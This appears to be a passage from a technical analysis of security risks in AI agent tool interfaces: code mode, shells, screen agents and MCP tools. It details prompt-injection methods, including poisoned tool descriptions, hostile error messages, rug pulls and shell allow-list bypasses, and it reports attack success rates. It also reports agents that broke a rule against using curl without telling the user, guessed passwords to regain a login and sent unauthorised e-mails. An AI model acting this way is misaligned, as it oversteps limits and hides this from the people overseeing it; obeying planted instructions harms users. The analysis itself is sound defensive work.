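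The 119 instances came from only 21 task templates, the tools were simulated and answered instantly, and Rai wrote both the tasks and the notes. Other studies broadly agree. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 function-calling problems, and 11 did at least as well with code as with JSON. The other three, all from OpenAI, did much worse with code. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0% and GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, because both wrote line breaks incorrectly and their longer programs crashed.

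Code mode doesn't help with every job. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide for developers, reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, with no change in accuracy. In simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, where each turn needed only one or two calls, scores also stayed the same, but costs rose by about 8%. The shop's agent would probably get similar results on ordinary complaints and save tokens only on jobs like the faulty lamps.

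### Sixteen attack classes

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) also found that code mode saved tokens and time, but concluded that it brings a "vastly expanded attack surface". They identified sixteen classes of attack and sorted them into five phases.

| Phase | Attack classes |
|---|---|
| Finding tools | Instructions in file or folder names; misleading tool names |
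| Writing the program | Hostile text in the context; misleading error messages |
| Running the program | Tool output that runs as code; tool output that alters a shell command or database query; hidden payloads that act only after decoding |
| Returning the result | False values; malformed responses; false roles or permissions |
| Effects on the system | Running an attacker's text as code; using dangerous system modules; sending data out; reading files outside the permitted area; exhausting memory or processing time; trying to escape the sandbox |

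The sixteen classes consist of ten ways into the agent and six things an attacker can do once inside. Felendler and colleagues themselves describe the fifth phase, which contains those six, as the consequences of earlier phases. Several of the ten ways in also exist without code mode. Hostile text in the context is ordinary prompt injection, and misleading tool names work on any model that reads a list of tools.

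The clearest new risk is that tool output can run as code. Suppose the refund program receives an order as text and passes it to a function that evaluates text as Python. A customer could then put a line of Python in the delivery notes, and the sandbox would execute it without the model reading it. This closely resembles SQL injection and has a similar remedy, which is to parse results strictly as data. Anthropic warns developers about this risk.

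The six effects depend on what the sandbox allows. A program in Cloudflare's isolate has no file system to read and, by default, no network to send data through. The researchers' setup separated the program from the model, but they note that it would need stronger isolation in real use. They analysed file access, resource exhaustion and sandbox escape only in theory.

### The four demonstrated attacks

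To show that such attacks work in practice, Felendler and colleagues built an MCP server for a database that controls who can open which doors. They gave the agent harmless requests, such as listing everyone with access to door C, and changed one part of the server for each attack. The agent ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The last column of the table gives the researchers' own assessment.

| What the attacker controls | What the agent did | Also works with single calls? |
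|---|---|---|
| The name and description of a file that the agent reads while looking for tools | Reversed the query and listed the people without access | Yes |
| A tool description that requires a step which breaks the connection | Kept writing new programs that failed | Yes |
| A tool that returns another person's passkey | Listed the wrong person's doors | No |
| The error message of a tool that inspects the database | Created an administrator account with access to every door | No |

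By this account, two of the four attacks are not specific to code mode, and the third probably isn't either. In that attack, the agent asked a tool for Emma's passkey, but the tool returned John's, and the agent used it to look up doors. An agent making single calls would receive the same wrong passkey and most likely copy it into the next query, because the passkey doesn't look suspicious and neither design can check whose it is.

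The fourth attack exploits the way agents correct their own programs. When a program crashes, the model uses the error message to write a new version, which the harness runs. Wang and colleagues had presented this loop as one of CodeAct's strengths. But whoever operates a tool also writes its error messages. In the demonstration, the message contained a database error followed by an instruction to create an administrator. The model included that step in its next program, and the sandbox ran it as an ordinary use of the available tools. Isolating the code did not help because the program never had to leave the sandbox.

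This attack could also work against an agent that makes single calls. In both designs the model reads the error message and then produces the next action, so the agent could respond by calling the tool that adds a user, and then the tool that grants access. Felendler and colleagues call the attack exclusive to code mode because, they argue, an error message is feedback with single calls and can't be executed. But code mode doesn't execute the message either.

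Other experiments show that text in a tool result can have this effect on agents that make one call at a time. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), researchers added an instruction to the result of one call and counted a success when the attacker's chosen value appeared in a later action. With GPT-4o mini, 12 of 20 attempts succeeded when the instruction was in the first result, two of 20 when it was in the third, and none when it was in the fourth or fifth. *CARI* (2026) attacked coding agents through failing tests and error reports. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that planted instructions succeeded more often in free text than in structured formats such as JSON. Error messages are usually free text in both designs.

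Code mode could still make the fourth attack more likely to succeed. A model normally rewrites its program after being told it failed, and two extra lines in a long program may attract less attention than two separate calls. The harness may also rerun programs automatically, whereas an agent that makes single calls gives a person more chances to step in. Measuring the effect would require running the same attacks on both designs and counting the successes. Felendler and colleagues report that success rates were similar for the two models they used, but give no rates for either design.

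Their choice of models also limits the findings. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were already old in 2026, and they were two of the three models that did badly with code in Patel and colleagues' tests. A model whose programs often crash receives more error messages. This did not affect the fourth attack, because the tool raised an error every time, but it could affect how often agents enter the correction loop in ordinary use.

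The researchers also tested a defence with several layers, which checks each program before running it and uses a separate model to look for instructions in tool descriptions, results and error messages before they reach the agent. The defence blocked all four attacks in every trial, although nobody tried to adapt the attacks to it. Most of these layers would also help an agent that makes single calls.

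### Whether the attack surface grows

If both designs offer the same tools with the same credentials, a program can affect outside systems only in ways that a long enough series of single calls also could. An agent with `refund_order` can refund every order in the shop either way. Code mode adds an interpreter, which can use up processing time and may have flaws that let a program escape. It also lets one model output trigger 212 refunds instead of one or a few.

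Code mode also gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the model. The refund program reads 212 orders, including their notes, but returns only the count and the total to the model, so an instruction hidden in the notes has no effect on it. This protection is lost if the model writes a program that prints the notes, which it may well do to check what the data looks like.

The attack surface therefore grows in some places and shrinks in others, and justifying the word "vastly" would require a measurement. Rai made a small one in a pilot with Qwen, planting instructions in tool results and checking whether the attacker's goal had been achieved in the simulated systems. The attacks succeeded in 16 of 108 runs (14.8%) with single calls and 10 of 108 (9.3%) with code mode.

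If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference ranges from a rate about 3 percentage points higher in code mode to one about 14 points lower. The pilot is therefore compatible with code mode being somewhat more dangerous, somewhat safer or neither. If the true rates matched the observed ones, a study would need more than 500 independent runs per design to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

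Those 108 runs are limited evidence because they came from one model and six tasks, and only one style of planted instruction ever worked. Rai wrote both the attacks and a filter against them, and describes the results as exploratory. The pilot doesn't contradict the demonstrations by Felendler and colleagues, because it did not test the hostile error messages or tools that return false information that they used. Its results do count against the idea that switching to code mode makes every kind of injection far more successful.

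No attack succeeded when Rai combined code mode with a router. The router left the agent with about 2.4 tools on average, so the tool the attacker needed was usually missing. The short list of tools explains this result more than the use of programs does. A poisoned tool description can also mislead the router.

### Reviewing the program and checking its calls

A person who reviews single calls sees the exact arguments of each one but doesn't know what the agent will do next. In code mode, they can read the whole program before it runs. They can see, for example, that the refund program uses two of the three available functions and never sends an e-mail. Software can make the same check by listing the functions that a program mentions, as long as the language doesn't let the program assemble a function's name while running.

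The text of the program does not show how many refunds it will make, because that depends on what `get_orders` returns. It also doesn't show values that arrive during the run. Suppose the program used the more flexible tool and contained this line:

```python
pay_refund(order.id, order.price, order.refund_account)
```

The line looks right, but if an attacker can edit the `refund_account` field, it sends the attacker the money for every altered order. This is within-tool hijacking carried out by a correct program. The wrong passkey in the third demonstrated attack worked the same way, and Felendler and colleagues note that the generated code looked correct on inspection.

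When a program calls many tools, the model doesn't see the intermediate results. If the model made each call itself, it might notice after a few refunds that they were all going to the same account, but the program keeps issuing them. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore recommends direct calls when each result needs fresh judgement. It is hard to tell how much safety an agent loses by using a program, because a model that reads every result also reads any instructions an attacker has planted there.

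The harness can still check each call. In the designs from OpenAI and Anthropic, a program pauses when it calls one of the developer's own tools, and the developer's harness receives an ordinary call labelled with the program it came from. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of each of these calls. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a runtime that intercepts and records each call before executing it. The agent program OpenClaw applies the same sandbox and approval rules to calls made from inside a program as to any others. A limit on the total amount refunded therefore still works in code mode, as long as the harness counts each call within a program separately.

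According to Anthropic's *Tool reference*, the strict setting guarantees that a tool's arguments match its schema, but developers can't use it for tools that programs may call. The harness or server has to validate the arguments for those tools.

Human approval is harder to fit into a running program. In early June 2026, Cloudflare's *Codemode* documentation still excluded any tool that needed approval. Later that month, Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* (2026) announced that programs could wait for approval. When a program reaches such a tool, the runtime stops it and shows the user the call and its arguments. If the user approves, the runtime restarts the program from the beginning. It supplies the recorded results of earlier calls instead of repeating them, then makes the approved call and continues. If the restarted program makes a call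 that differs from the one on record, the runtime ends it with an error.

If the user refuses, the program ends, but the actions it has completed remain in place. Cloudflare offers a separate rollback that undoes these actions in reverse order, but only those for which a developer has written an undo method, and there may be no such method for sending an e-mail.

If `refund_order` required approval, the lamp program would stop 212 times, and an employee would soon approve without looking. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval, to keep "a clear authorization boundary". Developers can enforce this by specifying whether the model may call each tool directly, from a program or both. The shop could let programs use only `get_orders` and add a tool, called directly, that refunds a list of orders. The program would print the 212 order numbers,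 the model would send them to the new tool in a single call, and the employee would approve the exact list once. The shop would lose a little of the saving because the order numbers would pass through the model's context, but the delivery notes would stay in the sandbox.

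## Shells and graphical interfaces

In code mode, a developer can limit a program to a catalogue of functions. Shells and graphical interfaces have no such catalogue, so the harness has little to check before a call runs.

### One string, many tools

When the model calls `bash(command)`, the harness passes the string to the shell, which reads it as a short program. The shop's agent might send this:

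```bash
grep -l "B-17" orders/*.txt | wc -l > count.txt
```

The shell replaces `orders/*.txt` with the names of the matching files and starts two programs. `grep` lists the orders that mention batch B-17, `wc` counts them, and `>` sends the count to a file. The operating system runs each program with the permissions of the agent's account. It checks whether that account may read the orders and write the file, but it has no record of which tools the harness offered the model.

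This one call searches, counts and writes. Other commands do the work of other narrow tools:

| Narrow tool | Shell command with the same effect |
|---|---|
| `read_file("notes.txt")` | `cat notes.txt` |
| `write_file("notes.txt", "done")` | `echo done > notes.txt` |
| `fetch_page("https://example.com")` | `curl https://example.com` |
| `query_database("SELECT ...")` | `psql -c "SELECT ..."` |
| `refund_order("1042")` | `curl` with the payment service's address and key, if the account can read the key |

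Suppose the shop's developers worry that the agent will overwrite files, so they remove `write_file` but keep `bash`. As with `refund_order`, removing the narrow tool gains them little. With R for a tool's reachable effects,

R(bash) ∪ R(write_file) = R(bash) if R(write_file) ⊆ R(bash)

When a shell and a narrower tool run under the same account on the same machine, an attacker can easily use the shell to get around checks inside the narrower tool. For example, if `write_file` rejects every path outside the project folder, an `echo` command in the shell can still write elsewhere because it never passes through that check.

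Removing the narrow tool does help if it has permissions that the shell lacks. Some harnesses run the shell in a sandbox and the file tools outside it, so `write_file` may be the only way to change certain files.

Agents sometimes use the shell to get around a narrower restriction even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case from internal use of a near-final version of the model. The agent could not retrieve a page through its web-fetching tool. Its instructions told it not to fetch addresses with shell commands and, if it could not reach a page, to tell the user and suggest alternatives. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned the rule, argued that it did not apply, and chose `curl`, which fetched the page. It did not tell the user that it had broken the rule.

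Anthropic found such attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In several, the agent tried to reach blocked websites by encoding the address differently or going through a mirror site. In another, an earlier version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox using a trick that had worked for an older model elsewhere. The request failed because this sandbox did not have the flaw the trick relied on. The rule about `curl` was only text in the model's context, whereas the sandbox blocked the connection regardless of what the model concluded about the rules.

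### Why lists of allowed commands leave gaps

A harness can inspect each string before the shell runs it and accept only commands on a list. Suppose the shop permits `git status`, `ls` and `make test`, and the harness checks only how each string begins. The string `git status; curl https://example.com` passes because it begins with `git status`, and the shell then also runs the `curl` command after the semicolon.

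To check each command in the string, the harness has to divide the string exactly as the shell will, because an attacker can exploit any difference between the two readings. Splitting at semicolons would miss commands that follow a pipe, a line break or an ampersand, and commands placed inside another command with `$(...)`. It would also split at semicolons inside quotation marks, which don't separate commands.

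Correct splitting identifies only the programs that a command starts directly, and many common programs can start others. `find` can run a command on every file it finds. `make test` runs whatever the project's Makefile contains, so an agent that may edit the Makefile and run `make test` can run any command, even one that isn't on the list. Options can also change what a program does, as with the `--output` option that attackers could insert into the git server's version-comparison tool. Some programs also run other programs named in their settings files.

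Rules about arguments have similar problems. A developer might permit `curl` only when the shop's web address comes immediately after it. That rule would reject a harmless command with an option before the address, and it would accept an address on the shop's site that redirects to another site. Anthropic has warned developers in its Claude Code documentation that such rules are fragile.

Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still, because the developer must think of every way to cause the unwanted effect. If the list forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, an attacker can still delete them with `find` and its delete option or a line of Python, or empty them with `>`.

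Better pattern-matching cannot fully solve the problem. A shell accepts a complete programming language, and Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will have a given effect. A checker can stay safe by rejecting every command it cannot analyse, but it will then reject many harmless commands too, and a person will have to review what it rejects.

A command list is much harder to get around if the harness doesn't use a shell. The harness can instead accept a program name and separate arguments and start the program directly, so that a semicolon is an ordinary character. If the developers also fix which options each program accepts, the tool becomes a set of narrow functions, and the agent loses most of the flexibility that made the shell attractive. Alternatively, they can keep the shell and run it in a sandbox, whose limits apply however the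 model writes a command.

*Takedown*, a 2025 security analysis of eight coding agents, found 15 security issues. By combining several issues, the researchers ran commands of their choice through five of the agents and extracted data through four, in both cases without user approval. Coding agents rely on many separate checks to control access to the shell, and an attacker needs only one path through them.

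### From screenshots to clicks

An agent that controls a screen works in a loop. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which processes the image alongside the text in its context. The model outputs an action such as `click(612, 344)` or `type("1042")`. If the harness halved the width and height of a 2560 by 1600 pixel screenshot before sending it, it doubles the click's coordinates to (1224, 688). The harness then has the operating system move the pointer and press the button, which sends the application the same signal as a mouse would. It waits for the screen to change and takes another screenshot.

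Browser agents often read the structure of a page, either alongside a screenshot or instead of one. A browser stores each page as a tree of elements. It can also produce an accessibility tree, designed for screen readers, which lists each button and field with its role and name. The harness numbers these elements, so the model may read `[17] button "Refund"` and output `click(17)`. The harness then looks up element 17 and clicks on it, so the model cannot miss the button by a few pixels.

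An agent that views a web page through screenshots is exposed to different planted text than one that reads the page's structure. A screenshot includes words inside pictures, which a filter that reads only the page's text would miss. The page structure can include text that the user cannot see, as in Greshake and colleagues' test of Bing Chat.

### One payment spread over five calls

With `pay_refund`, the order, the amount and the payee arrive together in a single call. In the browser, the same payment might look like this to the harness:

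```text
click(412, 300)
type("ACCOUNT-77")
click(412, 356)
type("60")
click(640, 420)
```

A schema can check that the coordinates lie on the screen and that the text is not too long, but it cannot check the payee, because the payee has no argument of its own. "ACCOUNT-77" might be a payee, a search term or part of a message. A source check like ToolFence's could still trace where the text came from, but the harness would have no way to determine which rule applies. The amount may not appear in any call, because the page might fill it in automatically. Pressing Enter could submit the form, send a message or accept a warning, depending on what is open.

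Page structure gives the harness more information about what the agent is about to do. For example, the harness can detect that the agent is about to press a button named "Send payment" and ask the user first. However, the button names come from the website. They are probably reliable on the shop's own administration page, but a hostile page can label any button "Next".

The model chooses its click from a screenshot, and the page may also change before the click arrives. For example, a notification could appear under the pointer. The harness can compare the screen with the screenshot again just before clicking, which shortens the time in which a change could go unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it.

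### Every account that is open in the browser

When a user logs in to a website, the site typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser attaches this cookie to later requests, and the site treats them as coming from the user. An agent that operates the user's own browser therefore needs no passwords. If the browser has open sessions with rights c₁ to cₙ, the agent's authority is

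c = c₁ ∪ c₂ ∪ … ∪ cₙ

A task that concerns only the courier's website still runs with access to the shop's bank and mailbox if an employee left them open.

Separate credentials for each service are easier to restrict than session cookies. A user can give an agent a Cloudflare token that only allows it to read firewall settings, whereas a session cookie normally allows it to do everything the user can do on the site.

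A browser's same-origin policy prevents code on one site from reading pages on another. An agent can carry information between sites because it reads pages on both. A hostile page cannot open the user's mailbox, but it can display instructions for the agent to open the mailbox, copy a message and enter it in a form on the hostile page. None of these steps violates the same-origin policy. The attacker may also use the mailbox to take over the user's other accounts, since many sites let anyone who controls an account's e-mail address reset its password.

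Ending a session does not always remove the access it gave. Anthropic reports that during one evaluation, an intermediate version of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service, tried common passwords, and eventually got in through another path that someone had left open. A separate browser profile that is logged in only to the accounts the task needs gives an agent less access to misuse.

Graphical agents can also take too much initiative when no attacker has planted instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes rare cases in which the model sent unauthorised e-mails to complete a task. Changing the model's instructions reduced some of this excessive initiative in coding, but not in graphical environments.

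### Planted instructions on the screen

VPI-Bench, a set of 306 test cases from 2025, showed that attackers can hijack graphical agents with text that is plainly visible on a page. The test cases imitated five kinds of online platform. In the worst combinations of agent and platform, the attacks deceived agents that controlled a whole computer 51% of the time and browser agents 100% of the time. The agents used models that have long since been replaced. Warnings in the system prompt helped only a little.

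Such attacks still worked in 2026. MIRAGE, a test of five agents that operate mobile phones, found success rates of 23.0% to 30.2%. The narrow range across agents suggests a common weakness more than a mistake in one product. Attackers have many chances to display text on a phone, because messages and notifications from strangers can appear on top of whatever the agent is doing.

Researchers found in 2026 that injections written as code succeeded 8.1 percentage points more often on average than injections in ordinary language. One possible reason is that models learn to resist orders written as sentences but treat code as routine input. If so, the finding matters particularly for agents with a shell, which routinely read code. However, planted instructions in JSON did worse than free text in the *ToolHazard* tests, so a technical format is not enough by itself to make an injection more effective.

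### Opus 4.6: zero in coding, 78.6% on a desktop

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give separate injection rates for coding, graphical desktops and browsers. In coding and on the desktop, the attacker is Shade, an automated system from the security company Gray Swan that improves its planted text by trying many versions. A scenario is one task for the agent with one goal for the attacker, and an attempt is one try at hijacking the agent in a scenario.

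Anthropic measured the following rates for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. These runs had no safeguards outside the model.

| Interface | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% within 200 attempts |
| Graphical desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts |
| Browser | 0.29% | 2.06% within 10 attempts |

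With safeguards, the success rates of desktop attacks fell to 9.7% of attempts and 57.1% of scenarios. Every attack failed on the coding interface, where an attacker could do the most damage because coding agents usually have a shell.

These results come from two tests with different attackers, though VentureBeat described them as what happens when someone moves "that same attack" from a coding environment to a graphical one. On the older desktop test, the attacker had succeeded in 0% of attempts against the previous model, Opus 4.5, with extended thinking, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. The old attacker also succeeded in 0% of attempts against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. The new one succeeded in 17.8%. Replacing the attacker therefore changed the desktop result by as much as the difference between the desktop and coding results.

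Anthropic also notes that the desktop test used simplified scenarios in which the agent could always find the planted text, and it expects lower rates in real use.

### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5: the gap closes

The July 2026 card for Opus 5 reports results for four models on the same three interfaces. This table again shows results with thinking and without safeguards. The first figure in each cell is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second is the number of scenarios with at least one success.

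| Model | Coding | Graphical desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 |

Attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded about equally often in coding and on the desktop, but they succeeded at least once in about a third of coding scenarios, compared with one in fourteen desktop scenarios. Opus 4.8 without thinking was more vulnerable in coding by both measures, with 17.44% of attempts succeeding there, compared with 6.21% on the desktop. Almost no attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded in coding or on the desktop, but attackers hijacked it in more than half of the browser scenarios.

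The ranking of the interfaces thus changes from model to model. The February result shows that a powerful interface is not necessarily easy to hijack, but the July results give no reason to think that shells are generally resistant.

Figures from different cards are not directly comparable. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the headline share of successful attack attempts rose from 0% to 7.03% in coding and from 0.29% to 31.5% in the browser, but fell from 17.8% to 7.14% on the desktop. Opus 4.8 may have been worse than Opus 4.6 in some respects, but the tests also changed. The February browser test had 389 scenarios, while the July test had 129, which Anthropic selected so that the agent always saw the attack. Comparisons within the July card are much safer, but it has no results for Opus 4.6, so nobody can separate the change in the model from the change in the test.

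Even the July figures for coding may understate the risk, because Gray Swan optimised the attacker against earlier models and then used it on the new ones. An attacker who worked directly on Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic had run a live bug bounty in which people attacked Opus 4.8 directly, but was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the July card. On the other hand, Gray Swan's attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and had practised on the same scenarios, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target's setup so well and risks detection with every attempt.

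### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula used earlier for harmful actions over many steps. For Opus 4.6 on the desktop, p is 17.8%, so the formula gives 79% after eight attempts and effectively 100% after 200. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios withstood far more attempts than the formula implies.

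The same calculation for Opus 5, with thinking and without safeguards, gives the following.

| Interface | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios the formula predicts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 27 of 40 | 13 |
| Graphical desktop | 200 | 9 of 14 | 1 |
| Browser | 10 | 41 of 129 | 11 |

About 15 of the 2,800 attempts in the desktop test succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen, so the overall average of 0.54% doesn't reflect the rate in any one scenario.

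Scenarios differ in difficulty, so applying the formula to their average success rate overestimates how many scenarios will have a successful attack. If attacks never succeed in one scenario and succeed 10% of the time in another, the average rate is 5%. At that rate, the formula predicts a success within 200 attempts in practically every scenario, but attacks succeed in only one of the two. Attempts within a scenario may also depend on each other, because the attacker learns from earlier failures.

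The pattern also appears in a benchmark built by Gray Swan, government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

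For a company that uses an agent, the scenario figure is often more informative than the average over all attempts. The shop's agent performs a few tasks repeatedly. If one of them resembles the weak desktop scenario, and each attempt independently has a 7.5% chance of success, 20 hostile e-mails give the attacker a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. If all the tasks resemble the other thirteen scenarios, many more e-mails may achieve nothing. The shop cannot tell from the average which case it is in.

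Safeguards can also affect the two measures differently. On the desktop, Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions, reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. The increase could easily be due to chance, but the probes clearly secured few, if any, of the vulnerable scenarios.

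### Zero across 129 browser scenarios

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. That result depends on auto mode, a set of safeguards that combines the probes with a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the scenarios and on 3.70% of attempts.

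Auto mode achieved almost the same result with much weaker models. It reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 71 to zero with Mythos 5, and from 81 to one with Opus 4.8. The zero therefore depends mainly on the safeguards, although even without them Opus 5 is a real improvement on Opus 4.8. A developer who runs Opus 5 in a different harness cannot assume the same protection. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for this kind of work, always runs at least the probes.

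Finding no vulnerable scenarios among 129 also doesn't rule out a low rate of vulnerability. If the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks that matter, up to 2.3% of those tasks could be vulnerable, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers may also design pages specifically to defeat auto mode. Anthropic had called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, written for the release of Opus 4.5.

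### The newest models

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. That would help in cases like the forbidden `curl` command, where no attacker is involved.

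The card also describes an exception, in which Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the exception as text that users paste in themselves. The model receives pasted text labeled as the user's, and training teaches models to obey text with that label. People who use coding agents often paste in error messages and setup instructions from websites, so an attacker could reach the shell without planting anything in a tool result.

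Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, released in early September, together with the fallback that users encounter. When a blocking classifier intervenes, Opus 4.8 may answer instead, so the rates describe the two models combined. In the July tests, Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack than Opus 5 on all three interfaces.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An injection rate reported under either name is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the safeguards that were running.

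### What a fair comparison of interfaces would need

The July tests differed in more than the interface. The coding test had 40 scenarios, the desktop test 14 and the browser test 129. Shade had 200 attack attempts per scenario in the coding and desktop tests, while professional security testers had 10 in the browser test. The strongest safeguards tested were probes for coding and the desktop, and auto mode for the browser. The tasks and the attackers' goals also differed, and some goals are easier than others to disguise as part of a task.

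To isolate the effect of the interface, researchers would give one model the same task through a shell, a desktop and a browser, with the same planted text and the same attacker goal. Aggarwal and Welleck made a similar comparison for ordinary performance by offering identical operations as text commands and as a graphical program. In a security test, researchers would have to ensure that the agent saw the planted text equally often in each condition. They would also have to let attackers adapt to each interface, since text that works in a file may not work in a screenshot.

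Even a fair comparison of success rates would leave out how much the attacker gains. In the shop's loss table, `bash` was no worse than `pay_refund` only if at most one hostile e-mail in 14,400 succeeded. Against Opus 5 in coding, about one attempt in 180 succeeded without safeguards and one in 560 with probes. Real attackers would probably succeed less often than this heavily optimised one, but their success rate would have to be about 26 times lower than the rate with probes for `bash` to be no worse than `pay_refund`.

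To show a success rate below one in 14,400 with 95% confidence, the shop would need about 43,000 independent attempts with no successes. Anthropic's coding test included 8,000 attempts per configuration, which were not independent.

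## Tool descriptions, large catalogues and combinations of tools

Each tool that a developer adds to an agent gives it another possible action and adds text to the model's context, because the model reads a tool's name, description and schema before deciding whether to call it. This text can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool, and with MCP, someone the developer doesn't know may have written it.

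*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) sorts attacks by the point at which a malicious tool can influence the model. An attacker can use the tool's name and description to influence the model while it plans, and the tool's arguments to request more information than the tool needs. The tool's response can contain planted instructions, like any other outside text.

### Poisoned descriptions, malicious code and later changes

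Suppose the shop's agent uses a courier company's MCP server, which offers a tool named `track_parcel`. A dishonest operator of that server could attack the shop in several ways.

| Attack | What the operator does | What a review before installation can find |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Hides instructions to the model in the name, description or schema | The instructions, if the reviewer reads the whole text |
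| Malicious tool code | Keeps the description harmless but makes the program behind it do something extra | The harmful code, if the operator publishes it |
| Changed description, or "rug pull" | Replaces a harmless description with a poisoned one after the shop has approved it | Nothing, because the text is still harmless |

*MCP-ITP* (2026) likewise lists tool poisoning and rug pulls as separate attacks. The difference matters for defence. A harness can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of a tool's description at approval and ask the user again if the hash no longer matches. This check cannot detect new code on the operator's own server, because the description can stay the same.

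Malicious code in a tool can also do harm without misleading the model. The model calls `track_parcel` to track a parcel, and the malicious code runs as part of that call. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that such a program normally can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier calls unless the model passes them as arguments. But if it runs on the user's machine, it inherits the agent's access to files, which may include passwords and the agent's stored memory.

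Hu and colleagues had language models write malicious tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, from stealing passwords to encrypting files. With the commercial models, each working tool cost one to four cents. The researchers also hid harmful functions in 5,727 real tools from public directories. Existing scanners missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

### The first demonstrations

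Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its example was a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to read the user's private login key first and pass it in an extra argument called `sidenote`. The programming assistant Cursor followed these instructions, and its approval window did not show the user the full description or the full argument.

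In another demonstration, a malicious server's description contained an instruction to send all e-mail to the attacker's address, and the agent followed it using the e-mail tool of a different, trustworthy server. A third demonstration combined this method with a rug pull. A "fact of the day" server changed its description after approval, and the new description caused the agent to leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate WhatsApp server.

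These attacks required only that the malicious description and the trustworthy tools be in the same model context. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed.

### Tools that insert themselves into a workflow

A description can redirect an agent without containing any obvious instruction. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026) examined malicious tools described as helpers for other tools. One target was a tool that finds financial news about a company and requires its stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. The researchers added a tool described as converting company names to tickers, and the agent called it before searching for news. This happened even with GPT-4o mini, which could already supply the correct tickers to the news tool without help.

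Such a helper can collect whatever an agent passes to it or return altered results. In another example, a video-search tool required a search term and a number separated by a comma. A malicious helper provided this formatting. When the user searched for a certain presidential candidate, the helper added the word "scandal", and the genuine search tool returned the results the attacker wanted. The code that added the word could be on the attacker's server, where the user couldn't inspect it.

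To find out how many tools have such openings, the researchers built a scanner that generates a malicious helper for a given tool and tries it on a test agent. They ran the scanner on 66 tools from two popular collections, LangChain and Llama-Index. The helpers entered the workflow of at least 75% of the tools. Among those, they could collect data in 72% of cases and corrupt information in 68%.

The 75% applies to agents that already have the malicious helper installed, so it isn't an estimate of how many agents are under attack. The researchers argue that installation is realistic because developers often import tools in bundles and many directories do little vetting. Some toolkits also fetch their tools' names and descriptions from a server when they start, so an operator can change them later.

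Many of these openings come from details that the designer left to the model. If the news tool accepted a company name and looked up the ticker itself, the agent would have less reason to call a converter. The video tool could take the search term and the number as separate arguments. Besides limiting the effects an attacker can reach, a more abstract tool therefore gives the agent fewer reasons to call other tools.

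### Attacks on coding agents

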